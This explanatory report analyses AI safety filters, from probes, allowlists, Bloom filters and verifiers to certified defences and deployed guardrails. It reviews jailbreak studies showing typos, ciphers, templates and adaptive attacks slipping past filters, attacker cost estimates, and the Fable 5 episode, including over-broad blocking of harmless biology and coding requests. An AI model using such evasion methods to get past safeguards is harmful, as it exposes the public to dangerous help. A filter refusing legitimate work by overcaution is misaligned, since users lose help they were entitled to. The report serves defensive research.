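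Companies already use filters that need less computing power than the model. One example is a linear probe, which estimates the probability of harm from a weighted sum of the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each token. The toxicity classifiers that Kezins and colleagues trained score text in a similar way. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over neighboring tokens during training, so that a single unusual token doesn't make the whole text look harmful.

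Their production system runs a probe on all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. The whole system uses about a fortieth of the computing power of their exchange filter alone, and it flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic in a trial. They found that probes and separate classifiers detect partly different signals, so combining them works better than using either alone.

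*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes similar work at Google DeepMind. The probes check prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests to help with cyberattacks. The best ones were about as accurate as a language model used as a filter, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. The measured error was lower still when a language model judged the 8% of cases where the probe's result was least certain, although the margins of error were wide. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini.

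These savings don't bring the false-negative rate to zero. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. According to *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), activation monitors are in many cases harder to bypass than text-only filters, because they are tied to the model's own understanding of its response. But *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) cites studies in which models evaded probes, and others in which probes relied on superficial features of the text. Someone could also build a malicious model that keeps the decrypted request scrambled. The theorem doesn't apply to a filter with access to the model's internals, but such a filter may still be unable to interpret them.

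### Intelligence and judgment

Ball and colleagues conclude that a separate, weaker system that sees only a powerful model's inputs and outputs can't make that model safe. They describe this as the inseparability of an aligned AI system's intelligence from its judgment.

Ball and colleagues apply the theorem to a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to use an AI that explains the world but pursues no goals as a guardrail for AI agents. Under the theorem, a guardrail weaker than the agent can't block every harmful prompt for every possible agent. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would still use the untrusted agent if the guardrail were equally capable. One answer is that the guardrail might be good at predicting harm but unable to do the agent's job, because its designers built it not to pursue goals.

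The 2026 version makes the stronger claim that the resources invested in safety must match or exceed those invested in capability. The theorem doesn't establish this. It rules out black-box filters that use far less computing power than the model, but not ones that use half as much, and it doesn't show that an equal amount would be enough. Probes also suggest that access to the model's internal computation can partly substitute for computing power. A probe adds almost nothing to the computing power needed to run the model because it reuses that internal computation, which is unavailable to a filter with access only to text.

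## Filters that do have zero false negatives

A filter with very little computing power can have zero false negatives if its task is simple enough. The simplest such filter blocks every text that is not on a list of approved texts, called an allowlist.

### Fixed menus and allowlists

Suppose a bank's chatbot accepts only 200 questions, which customers pick from a menu, and the bank's staff have checked that each one is harmless. No other text reaches the model, so nobody can submit a jailbreak, even with unlimited attempts and a copy of the list. The bank has restricted the inputs to an independent set of the conflict graph. However, customers can't ask harmless questions that aren't on the menu.

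This guarantee covers only the model's input. If the model writes a new answer each time, random sampling could still produce a harmful answer to an approved question. The bank can prevent this by storing one checked answer for each question, but then it no longer needs the model to answer customers.

An allowlist can also fail if the filter doesn't compare the whole input. Linux has an allowlist of commands that ordinary programs may send to a computer's Bluetooth hardware. Kernel Dispatch's *Linux mainline update* (2026), part of a daily digest of Linux changes, describes a flaw in this filter that developers fixed in September 2026. Each command includes a 10-bit number, but the filter checked only the last 7 bits. If command 5 was on the list, programs could also send command 133 even if it wasn't, because the two numbers differ by 128 and so end in the same 7 bits. The repaired filter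 rejects any number too large for it to represent.

### Blocklists and Bloom filters

A blocklist filter blocks the texts on its list and passes all others. If it compares texts exactly, it blocks every listed text, no matter who sends it, and causes no false positives among unlisted texts. However, it also passes harmful texts that nobody has listed.

A long blocklist can take up a lot of memory. A Bloom filter, which Burton Howard Bloom proposed in 1970, stores the list in less memory but produces some false positives. It consists of a row of bits that all start at 0, and k hash functions, each of which turns any text into a seemingly random position in the row. To list a text, the designer sets the bits at its k positions to 1. To check a text, the filter looks up its k positions and blocks the text if all of those bits are 1. Nobody ever resets a bit to 0, so the bits for a listed text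 stay at 1 and the filter always blocks it.

The filter blocks an unlisted text only if other texts happen to have set all of its bits. If a share ρ of the bits are 1, the probability of this is ρ^k, as *Algorithms with Predictions* (2020) explains. With half the bits set and seven hash functions, the false-positive rate is

(1/2)^7 = 1/128 ≈ 0.8%

Such a filter needs about 10 bits per listed text, so a list of a million texts needs about 1.3 megabytes, however long the texts are. Using more memory can lower the false positive rate. With 20 hash functions and about 29 bits per text, the rate falls to about one in a million.

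If somebody changes one comma in a listed text, the hash functions give the new version seven new positions, and the probability that all seven bits are 1 is again 1/128. The filter therefore passes the edited copy about 99.2% of the time, like any other unlisted text.

*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used a Bloom filter to stop language models from repeating their training data. Each time the model chooses a token, the filter checks whether that token would complete a listed sequence from the training data. If so, the model has to choose a different token. A filter that listed every ten-token sequence in an 800-gigabyte collection of text took up 40.5 gigabytes. A version that listed only the sequences that occurred more than once took up 1.6 gigabytes, but it could miss sequences that occurred once.

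The filter stopped every listed sequence, but models still produced near copies of their training data. The copies had spelling errors, different spacing or "&" in place of "and", although nobody had asked the models to evade the filter. Users can also get near copies on purpose. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had a filter against suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. Copilot would not complete a well-known function from the video game *Quake*, but Ippolito and colleagues got the whole function by giving the variables French names.

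Exact matching is more useful when the harm comes from the exact wording. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025) describes BloomScrub, a system that uses a Bloom filter to find long word-for-word quotations in a model's output and then rewrites them. If rewriting doesn't bring a quotation under the permitted length, the system can withhold the answer. This can rule out long quotations, but not close paraphrases.

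A neural network can also have zero false negatives on a fixed list if a Bloom filter backs it up. *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters, and Optimizing by Sandwiching* (2019) analyzes this combination. The network scores each text, and the system blocks any text that scores above a threshold. The designer runs the network on the entire list in advance and puts every text it misses into the Bloom filter. The network or the backup then catches every listed text, however poor the network is. If the network catches half of the list, the backup can be about half the size of a Bloom filter for the whole list. *Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters* (2025) notes that the combination reduces false positives without adding false negatives.

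An AI company could use this design to guarantee that its filter blocks every jailbreak prompt it has on record. It would have to rebuild the backup each time it retrained the network. The network might also catch new prompts and reworded versions of old ones, but the guarantee wouldn't cover them.

### Program verifiers

A program verifier can approve programs that nobody has listed. It passes a program only if it can prove that the program obeys certain rules, so it accepts a decidable subset of the safe programs. Scrivens's verifier for changes to a model's parameters works the same way.

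Linux has a verifier for eBPF, a system that lets users add small programs to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A bad program there could crash the computer or give an attacker control of it. Before a program runs, the verifier examines every path through it. According to *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025), the rules say that a program must:

- access only the memory it has permission to use
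- treat each piece of data as the correct type
- release any locks and other resources it takes
- finish running, without overflowing its limited working memory

If the verifier works correctly, no program that breaks these rules gets through, even if an attacker wrote it with full knowledge of the verifier. The price is that the verifier rejects some safe programs. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give an example of a program with an 800-byte block of memory. The program first writes u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800. It then writes at most 800 − u more bytes, starting where the first write ended. The second write can never go beyond byte 800, because

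u + (800 − u) = 800

However, the verifier tracks a separate range for each number and does not track how the numbers are related. It records that the second write's start and length are each between 0 and 800. According to these ranges, the write could end as late as byte 1,600, so the verifier rejects the program.

Two recent systems let programmers overcome such a rejection by supplying a proof that the program is safe. The proof for this example has 33 steps. The kernel only has to check the proof, which is much easier than finding one. Cai and colleagues report that these systems can get the kernel to accept thousands of safe programs that the verifier used to reject. This reduces false positives without allowing any false negatives, as long as the proof checker is correct.

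### What bugs do to the guarantee

*eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) counts 2,766 flaws in eBPF from 2016 to 2025, including 520 in the verifier. Some of these, though not necessarily all, let harmful programs through. One flaw, CVE-2022-23222, involved a program that asked the kernel for memory and received an address, or 0 if the request failed. The program copied this value, added 1 to the copy, and then checked whether the original was 0. If it was, the verifier recorded the copy as 0 too, when it was really 1. An attacker could use this error to read and change memory that should have been off limits.

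Developers are still finding such flaws. Kernel Dispatch's *Linux mainline* (2026) describes September 2026 fixes for several errors that had let unsafe programs pass.

Proof checkers can have bugs too. Cai and colleagues found 13 in a checker of about 5,000 lines. The checker accepted the conclusions of some types of proof step without checking them, so an attacker could forge a proof and get an unsafe program into the kernel. They wrote a replacement, Keel, with a computer-checked proof that it accepts only valid proofs. Keel rejected the forged proofs. Of 1,891 other proofs, it accepted all that the old checker had accepted, plus 16 valid ones that the old checker had rejected. It was also 1.3 times as fast in the kernel.

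Keel's guarantee depends on components that its proof assumes are correct, including the verifier code that determines what a programmer has to prove and the compiler that turns Keel into machine code. A bug in either could let a harmful program through.

Even a verifier without bugs can pass a program that does a kind of harm its rules don't cover. *Heimdall* (2026) describes nine types of bug in programs that the eBPF verifier accepts. In the worst case, a program leaked about 4 kilobytes of kernel memory for each filename it handled, including addresses that Linux keeps secret to make attacks harder. The verifier's rules are mainly meant to prevent programs from crashing or hanging the kernel, so accepting a program that leaks information may be correct under those rules.

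### Erase-and-check

Nobody has comparable formal rules for harmful meaning in ordinary language. Some researchers have therefore tried to prove only that a filter will still catch a harmful prompt after an attacker has changed it in certain ways.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, erase-and-check, designed against attackers who add strings of gibberish to harmful prompts. It uses an existing classifier as its base filter. In the simplest version, the attacker may add up to d tokens at the end of the prompt. Erase-and-check runs the base filter on the full prompt, then removes up to d tokens from the end, one at a time, and runs the filter again after each removal. It blocks the prompt if the base filter flags any version.

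Suppose the base filter flags a harmful prompt P, and an attacker adds up to d tokens to the end of it. One of the shortened versions that erase-and-check tests is then exactly P, so it blocks the prompt whatever the added tokens are. This improves on the base filter alone. In one test, an automated attack got every harmful prompt past a classifier based on the language model DistilBERT by adding only 12 tokens.

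The certificate applies only to harmful prompts that the base filter catches in their original form. Kumar and colleagues found that Llama 2, used as the base filter, caught 92% of 520 harmful prompts. The other 8%, about 42 prompts, have no certificate, and an attacker might get some of them through without adding anything. The DistilBERT classifier caught all 120 of its harmful test prompts, but zero misses in 120 prompts is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 2.5%. The certificate also doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request, translates it or puts it in code.

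The number of versions erase-and-check must examine depends on how many tokens the attacker may add and where. This table shows that number for a submitted prompt of 100 tokens, up to 20 of which the attacker may have added.

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | About 7 × 10^20 |

For scattered tokens, the method is practical only when the limit on added tokens is very low. On a single high-end graphics processor, the DistilBERT version took 0.32 seconds per prompt for up to two added tokens, 4.59 seconds for up to four and 28.11 seconds for up to six. Kumar and colleagues also tested faster variants that check only some of the shortened prompts, but these have no certificate.

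Checking more versions also makes false positives more likely. Even a perfect base filter would cause some, because removing words can make a harmless prompt harmful. For example, "How do I kill my neighbor's weeds" becomes a question about murder without its last few tokens. These false positives were uncommon in the tests, where the Llama 2 version passed 97% of harmless prompts when it checked versions with up to 20 tokens removed from the end.

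A newer certificate has a similar limit. It covers every attack that changes up to a certain number of tokens, but none that change more. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which runs a model on many copies of a prompt, each with different parts randomly removed, and combines the results. In tests on Llama 3, this lowered the success rate of one family of attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%.

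### Average risk and the worst input

Other guarantees cover a system's average risk rather than its response to every possible attack. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) describes a system that checks an answer one claim at a time as the model writes it. If a separate guardrail model flags a claim, the system goes back and generates a different one.

To certify the system, Kang and colleagues run it on a set of calibration prompts and have the guardrail model score each answer's risk from 0 to 1. From the average score, they calculate an upper limit on the true average risk at a chosen confidence level. For example, if the average score on 500 prompts is 0.02, the upper limit at 95% confidence is a little under 0.04. If every answer scores 0, the limit is the usual 3/n for a clean test, or about 0.006 for 500 prompts.

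The paper's theorem is worded as if this limit applied to the risk of each answer, but its proof limits only the average. A system that is safe on 96% of prompts and always fails on the other 4% has an average risk of 4%, and an attacker who finds one of the failing prompts can use it every time.

The certificate also measures risk using the guardrail model's own scores, so a harmful answer that the guardrail scores as safe adds little or nothing to the measured risk. The limit applies only if future prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the quality of the guardrail and that new kinds of attack may compromise it.

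The three toxicity classifiers that Kezins and colleagues trained show how different average and worst-case results can be. Besides drawing boxes around the toxic texts inside each classifier, they fitted bell curves to them and calculated how much of the resulting distribution each classifier would catch. At the threshold with the best balance of errors, the GPT-2 classifier caught 90%, Llama 80% and BERT 55%. At a more cautious threshold, BERT caught 100%, but its boxes still contained points that it would let through. Such points can have almost no effect on the average if they are very unlikely under the fitted distribution.

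A proof about a model's internal states may also fail to guarantee anything about the text it writes. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents BarrierSteer, which uses a technique engineers developed to keep machines such as robots within safe limits. A small neural network learns from examples which of the language model's internal states go with safe answers. If the model leaves these safe states while writing, BarrierSteer adjusts its internal state slightly to bring it back.

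Tran and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about how the internal state changes between tokens, the correction moves the model toward the learned safe region. However, the network may have learned the wrong region, so a state inside that region could still produce harmful text. They therefore disclaim "strict worst-case guarantees for generated text".

Across four language models, nine standard attacks succeeded between 0% and 1.3% of the time on average, but an adaptive attack succeeded between 1.6% and 53% of the time. The 0% and 53% rates both came from Gemma-2-9B. The next table shows the results for another model, Qwen2-1.5B, as Tran and colleagues increased the strength of the corrections.

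| Strength | Standard attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused | Score on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.20% | 56.8% | 28.0% | 55.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.66% | 24.8% | 29.4% | 55.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.06% | 12.7% | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| 1.0 | 0.00% | 2.7% | 76.9% | 37.8% |

At the highest strength, no standard attack succeeded, but some adaptive attacks did, even though the system refused more than three-quarters of the harmless test prompts.

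### What the guarantees have in common

Filters can guarantee zero false negatives when they have a narrow input language, a formal definition of harm or an adversary with limited options.

| Filter | Inputs it accepts | What counts as harmful | Attacks it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed menu | Approved texts only | Whatever the people who check the menu consider harmful | All |
| Exact blocklist | Any text | A match with a listed text | All |
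| eBPF verifier | Programs in one language | Breaking one of a set of formal rules | All |
| Erase-and-check | Any text | Any prompt that the base filter flags | Adding up to d tokens |

A general-purpose chatbot usually has none of these advantages. Its users can write anything, its policy depends on what the text means, and attackers can reword a request as much as they like. Its designer can still guarantee zero false negatives for a narrower part of the system. For example, if the chatbot writes and runs programs, a verifier can check each program before it runs, though no such check exists for the rest of the conversation.

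## How deployed filters perform under attack

Commercial chatbots accept almost any text, and nobody has proved that their filters have zero false negatives. The evidence comes from tests and from incidents after release. A few spelling mistakes can fool some filters, while thousands of attempts against other systems found almost no successful attacks.

Some of the failures can be fixed, because another filter or a later version of the same one classifies the same texts correctly. Others occur because harmless users and attackers send the same text and need the same answer.

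### Jailbreaks against models with filters

Researchers have tested most jailbreaks on models without filters, which overstates how well the jailbreaks would work against a commercial service. Xin and colleagues tried ten jailbreak techniques on seven language models and checked whether each of six filters would have caught the prompt or the answer.

They also gave the filters plain prompts, without any jailbreak, from their set of harmful and harmless pairs.

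| Filter | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 23% | 5% |
| LlamaGuard | 4% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 53% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 3% | 12% |
| o3 | 1% | 14% |

PromptGuard had no false negatives only because it blocked everything. The last filter, o3, is a general-purpose OpenAI reasoning model that the researchers asked to judge the texts.

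Many of the false positives look fixable. For example, a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved set off filters, apparently because of the word "bomb". Its harmful counterpart was a request for instructions on making a bomb. The two requests need different answers, so a filter that can tell them apart can block only the harmful one. LlamaGuard correctly classified roughly 95% of both kinds of prompt.

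Filters also caught most of the jailbreaks. On Mistral-7B, a small open model, one automated technique drew harmful answers to 98% of the requests when there was no filter. OpenAI's filter missed both the prompt and the answer in 28% of cases, LlamaGuard in 8% and o3 in 1%. Across all the combinations of technique and model that the researchers tested, o3 never missed more than 9%. (These figures count everything that got past a filter, including attacks that failed to draw a harmful answer.)

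Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every technique can be detected by at least one filter. But a company has to choose its filters before it knows which technique an attacker will use. For example, one technique that presents requests as programming tasks got past OpenAI's filter 81% of the time on one model, but past o3 only 2% of the time. A company could run several filters and block whatever any of them flags, but it would then block at least 14% of harmless prompts if the set included o3, and 100% if it included PromptGuard.

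The attacks in these tests also took no account of the filter. In a smaller experiment, Xin and colleagues adapted one technique to keep revising the prompt until the attack succeeded and the answer also got past OpenAI's filter. With the filter in place, the original attack succeeded 28.4% of the time and the adapted one 88.3%, compared with 97.6% when there was no filter. The adapted attack needed an average of 3.4 rounds of revision instead of 2.0. OpenAI's filter was one of the weaker ones on plain prompts, so a better filter might hold up longer.

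### Misspelled, disguised and coded prompts

An attacker may not need a jailbreak technique to fool a filter. Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 15 models that developers can use as filters. They gave each one 100 clearly harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones, then altered the wording without changing what the prompts asked for.

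The table shows the results for two of the models, Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 8B. Llama Guard 3 8B accounted for 56% of all downloads of such filters from the model-sharing site Hugging Face as of February 2025. The figures for missed prompts are for an attacker who picks the most effective variant of each alteration for each prompt. The figures for blocked prompts are for the variant that caused the most false positives.

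| Alteration | Llama Guard: harmful missed | Llama Guard: harmless blocked | Granite Guardian: harmful missed | Granite Guardian: harmless blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Typos in keywords | 20% | 2% | 5% | 27% |
| Disguised keywords | 32% | 21% | 4% | 92% |
| Ciphers | 100% | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Euphemisms | 32% | Not tested | 6% | Not tested |

Correcting the spelling of misspelled prompts before Llama Guard classifies them would probably remove many of its errors on them. Granite Guardian missed far fewer altered prompts, but this seems to be partly because it treated odd-looking text as harmful. It blocked up to 92% of harmless prompts with disguised keywords.

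Neither filter could decode the ciphers reliably. Granite Guardian passed all 200 prompts in one cipher and blocked all 200 in another, regardless of their content. A filter that can't decode the text can't distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. But many language models can decode these well-known ciphers, and a filter with the same ability could tell the prompts apart.

Euphemisms are harder to assess because a vague phrase may have an innocent meaning as well as a harmful one, and a filter that blocks the phrase would then block some harmless prompts too. Bassani and Sanchez didn't test harmless prompts with similar wording, so we can't tell how many a filter would have to block to catch the remaining harmful ones.

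Their results also show how little an average can reveal about the worst case. They inserted the harmful requests into 84 jailbreak templates that people had posted online. Llama Guard 3 8B missed only 10% of the resulting prompts, but for every one of the 100 requests, at least one template got through. This is what one would expect if the templates worked independently, because the chance that all 84 fail would be

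0.9^84 ≈ 0.014%

In another test, a computer searched for extra tokens that would make each filter pass a harmful prompt. A single token was enough 44.5% of the time on average. Four tokens got at least 81 of the 100 prompts past each filter.

The study didn't test whether the models behind the filters would have answered these prompts. It also covered only small models with publicly available weights, not the filters that AI companies run on their own services.

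### What a cost of attack measures

A pass rate measures the share of test prompts that get past a filter, but not how hard it is to find a method that works. Suppose filters A and B each pass 1% of attack prompts. With filter A, one technique in 100 works on every harmful request, while with filter B, every technique works on a random 1% of requests. Filter A gives much less protection, because an attacker who finds the working technique can reuse it for any question, whereas an attacker facing filter B has to search again for each new one.

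In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the cost is roughly the product of three quantities:

- the price of one attempt
- the number of candidate jailbreaks the attacker has to try before finding one that works
- the average number of attempts needed to test a candidate

Attackers can keep the third quantity low by discarding bad candidates early. Suppose that an attempt costs 2 cents. The attacker tries each candidate on 8 harmful requests, and drops it unless it works on at least half. If 5% of candidates survive and each survivor gets 95 more attempts, the average candidate takes 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts. If one candidate in 100 proves to be universal, the expected cost is

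100 × 12.75 × $0.02 = $25.50

A developer can raise the attacker's cost by making working candidates rarer or by closing the accounts of people who keep triggering the filter, although FAR.AI's formula doesn't include account closures. Against a filter with zero false negatives, the cost would be infinite because no candidate would work.

FAR.AI combined 67 techniques, most of them public, into 1,000 random candidate attacks and another 500 that an experienced tester chose. It tried them on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one domain. The targets were commercial services, so the results reflect the models' training as well as their filters.

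| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert candidates | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | At least $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | At least $14,200, if one exists |

The figures of $58 and $278 are FAR.AI's spending on each model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, some of which may be near copies of each other. Its more careful estimate, which uses the formula above and allows for near copies, is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. Random search found no universal jailbreak for either model in biology.

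The two methods rank the models in the same order but can rank domains differently. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, lists cybersecurity as the cheapest domain to jailbreak for Grok 4.5, at $24. By the more careful estimate, cybersecurity is the most expensive of the four domains where random search found universal jailbreaks for that model.

The $14,200 figure, which comes from the 3/n rule for clean tests, is the expected cost of finding a universal jailbreak if jailbreaks occur at the highest rate the clean result allows. It therefore applies only to this way of searching. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which it says can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, so a skilled attacker might need less money.

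Many universal jailbreaks could also exist despite the clean results. FAR.AI's techniques can form more than 100 million combinations. Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random ones is consistent with a rate of 0.3%, or 300,000 universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI's automatic grader also missed 23.6% of the successful attacks in a check against human judgments.

Most of the failures of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro look repairable, because two competing systems withstood the same attacks and few honest users would need the answers. FAR.AI designed half of the requests to have little or no legitimate use, and the other half were openly harmful. Grok also improved in biology, where the expert candidates included ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 but none for Grok 4.5. Harmful and legitimate requests may overlap more in chemistry and explosives. Specialist reviewers in those domains agreed less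 often about whether requests were harmful, possibly because the same procedures have industrial and educational uses.

However, the ranking doesn't count false positives. When FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July, Anthropic was still blocking almost all biology questions on it, including harmless ones, so the model's clean record in biology is less impressive than the same record for a model that answers ordinary biology questions.

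A strong filter on one model also prevents less harm if attackers can switch to another model. An attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 on random search against Fable 5, but could find a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons on Grok 4.5 for about $100.

### Constitutional classifiers from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic has published results for successive versions of its filters, which show how much a filter can be improved. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against an unguarded model and 4.4% of the time against one protected by the first-generation filter, from early 2025.

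Further testing showed that attackers could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces and have the model put them together, or get the model to describe dangerous substances in innocent terms. The first-generation filter judged prompts and answers separately, so an answer about "food flavorings" could pass even if the prompt had made clear that the words stood for something else.

The later filter for whole exchanges resolves this conflict. It cut successful attacks by more than half but needed 50% more computing power. Anthropic then added the lightweight first-stage probe, which reduced the whole system's extra computation to about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. The refusal rate on harmless requests also fell by 87%. Anthropic therefore reduced false positives, successful attacks and extra computation between 2025 and 2026. It could not have reduced both kinds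 of error at once if true overlap had caused most of the earlier errors.

Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the new system over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, which Anthropic reports as a rate of 0.005 per 1,000 attempts. That rate depends on how testers chose their attempts, and a tester who makes thousands of useless ones lowers it, so it isn't a false-negative rate for harmful requests in general. It also doesn't measure how often an attacker could succeed after finding the vulnerability. Cunningham and colleagues report that outside experts also found universal jailbreaks.

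Jailbreaks can also make a model less useful to the attacker. Some attacks cut a model's score on a test of advanced science questions from 74% to as low as 32%. Other attacks lowered the score less, and Anthropic expects attackers to find methods that preserve more of the model's ability. *AI Security Leaderboard* cites newer research in which the loss disappears as models become more capable, so developers can't count on jailbreaks to weaken a model.

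### The Fable 5 episode

In June 2026, a dispute over one jailbreak took two of Anthropic's models offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, including filters that block cybersecurity requests.

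Anthropic set these filters to block many requests that it considered probably harmless and to let through only those that looked clearly safe. It calls this a safety margin. The margin was larger than for any earlier model, and Anthropic expected it to frustrate users. Anthropic wanted an attacker who got slightly past the filter to get only the harmless requests in the margin through, not the dangerous ones.

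On June 12, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those who work at Anthropic, from both models. Anthropic shut the models off for everyone because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. According to Axios' *Scoop*, an administration official said that another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos had alarmed the government, though Anthropic describes the jailbreak as one of Fable 5. The official also said the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success.

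The White House also reportedly demanded that no jailbreak work on the model. Taken literally, this requires zero false negatives against every possible attack, which testing cannot establish.

Anthropic objected on the day of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company said it suspected that "perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible for any model provider" and argued that applying the same standard to all companies would essentially halt the release of new frontier models. It aimed to limit most attackers to narrow jailbreaks, make universal ones very expensive, and detect and stop successful attacks quickly. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its release without finding a universal jailbreak.

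Outside specialists also treat jailbreaks as flaws to find and fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (2026) that researchers consistently find ways around safeguards and that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Their account and Anthropic's suspicion are evidence about current practice, but they don't prove that a perfect filter is impossible.

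The government still had good reasons to worry. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Because Fable 5 is the same model, only its safeguards kept that ability from the public. Another company got past those safeguards within three days of release, and the government couldn't immediately know whether the same approach would lead to something worse. Most of the evidence that the jailbreak was minor came from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in keeping the model available.

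The official's stated goal was to keep the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, possibly within a few weeks. This goal is also more modest than a perfect filter, but such a delay can reduce the damage from an attack even if the filter never improves, because defenders can use the time to fix vulnerable software.

Later evidence supports Anthropic's view of this jailbreak. In the company's tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same demonstration code. Controls on foreign nationals were also a poor way to separate attackers from defenders, since both groups include Americans and foreigners.

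Whether the jailbreak produced a false negative depends on whose policy one applies. Anthropic considered the results routine defensive work of a kind the filter blocked only as a precaution. If so, the filter had let through a harmless request. An official who considers any help with finding vulnerabilities dangerous would count the same request as a false negative.

The request looks like one that both attackers and legitimate users would send. Anthropic describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which programmers do every day. An attacker could send the same code to learn where the flaws are. Blocking such requests would stop programmers as well as attackers.

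Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. The classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, a less capable model, so harmless users get a weaker answer instead of none. Anthropic says that when the classifier misses the technique, the model may give information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

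The government therefore accepted a model on which even the reported jailbreak might occasionally work. Government researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. A 1% chance of success would not deter an attacker who can keep trying, so the 99% block rate is reassuring mainly because this jailbreak gave access to so little.

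### A narrower biology classifier

Fable 5's biology filter was even broader at launch. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions because it considered the possible harm catastrophic and thought a more precise filter would take weeks or months to develop. The system passed the blocked questions to a less capable model, as it did with blocked cybersecurity requests.

On August 7, Anthropic narrowed the filter. After the change, the system diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic consulted experts, rewrote the list of permitted and forbidden content in more detail and retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable 5 can now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology.

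Most of the earlier false positives could therefore be fixed. The first classifier was too broad, since a filter can block a request for help with a biological weapon without blocking a student's question about cells. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally blocks harmful requests, but it gives no false-negative rate, so the 85% reduction in false positives doesn't show whether more harmful requests now get through.

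Anthropic still blocks many requests in areas where legitimate and dangerous research overlap. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain off limits on Fable 5, although drug developers need help with them. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against. Researchers developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. An attacker can present a dangerous project as research of this kind.

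Anthropic plans to give vetted professionals access to this kind of help. Until then, blocked requests go to a weaker model, which gives a biologist some help, but Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

### Grading jailbreaks by severity

During the Fable 5 episode, the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposal in *Redeploying Fable 5* scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

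| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | It significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works for one narrow task | It works for many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

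By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on breadth, and low on capability gain because weaker models could do the same work. It might score higher on ease of weaponization, since it apparently took little more than a simple request. A government that focused on how easily the safeguards failed could reach a different conclusion from a company that focused on what the attacker gained.

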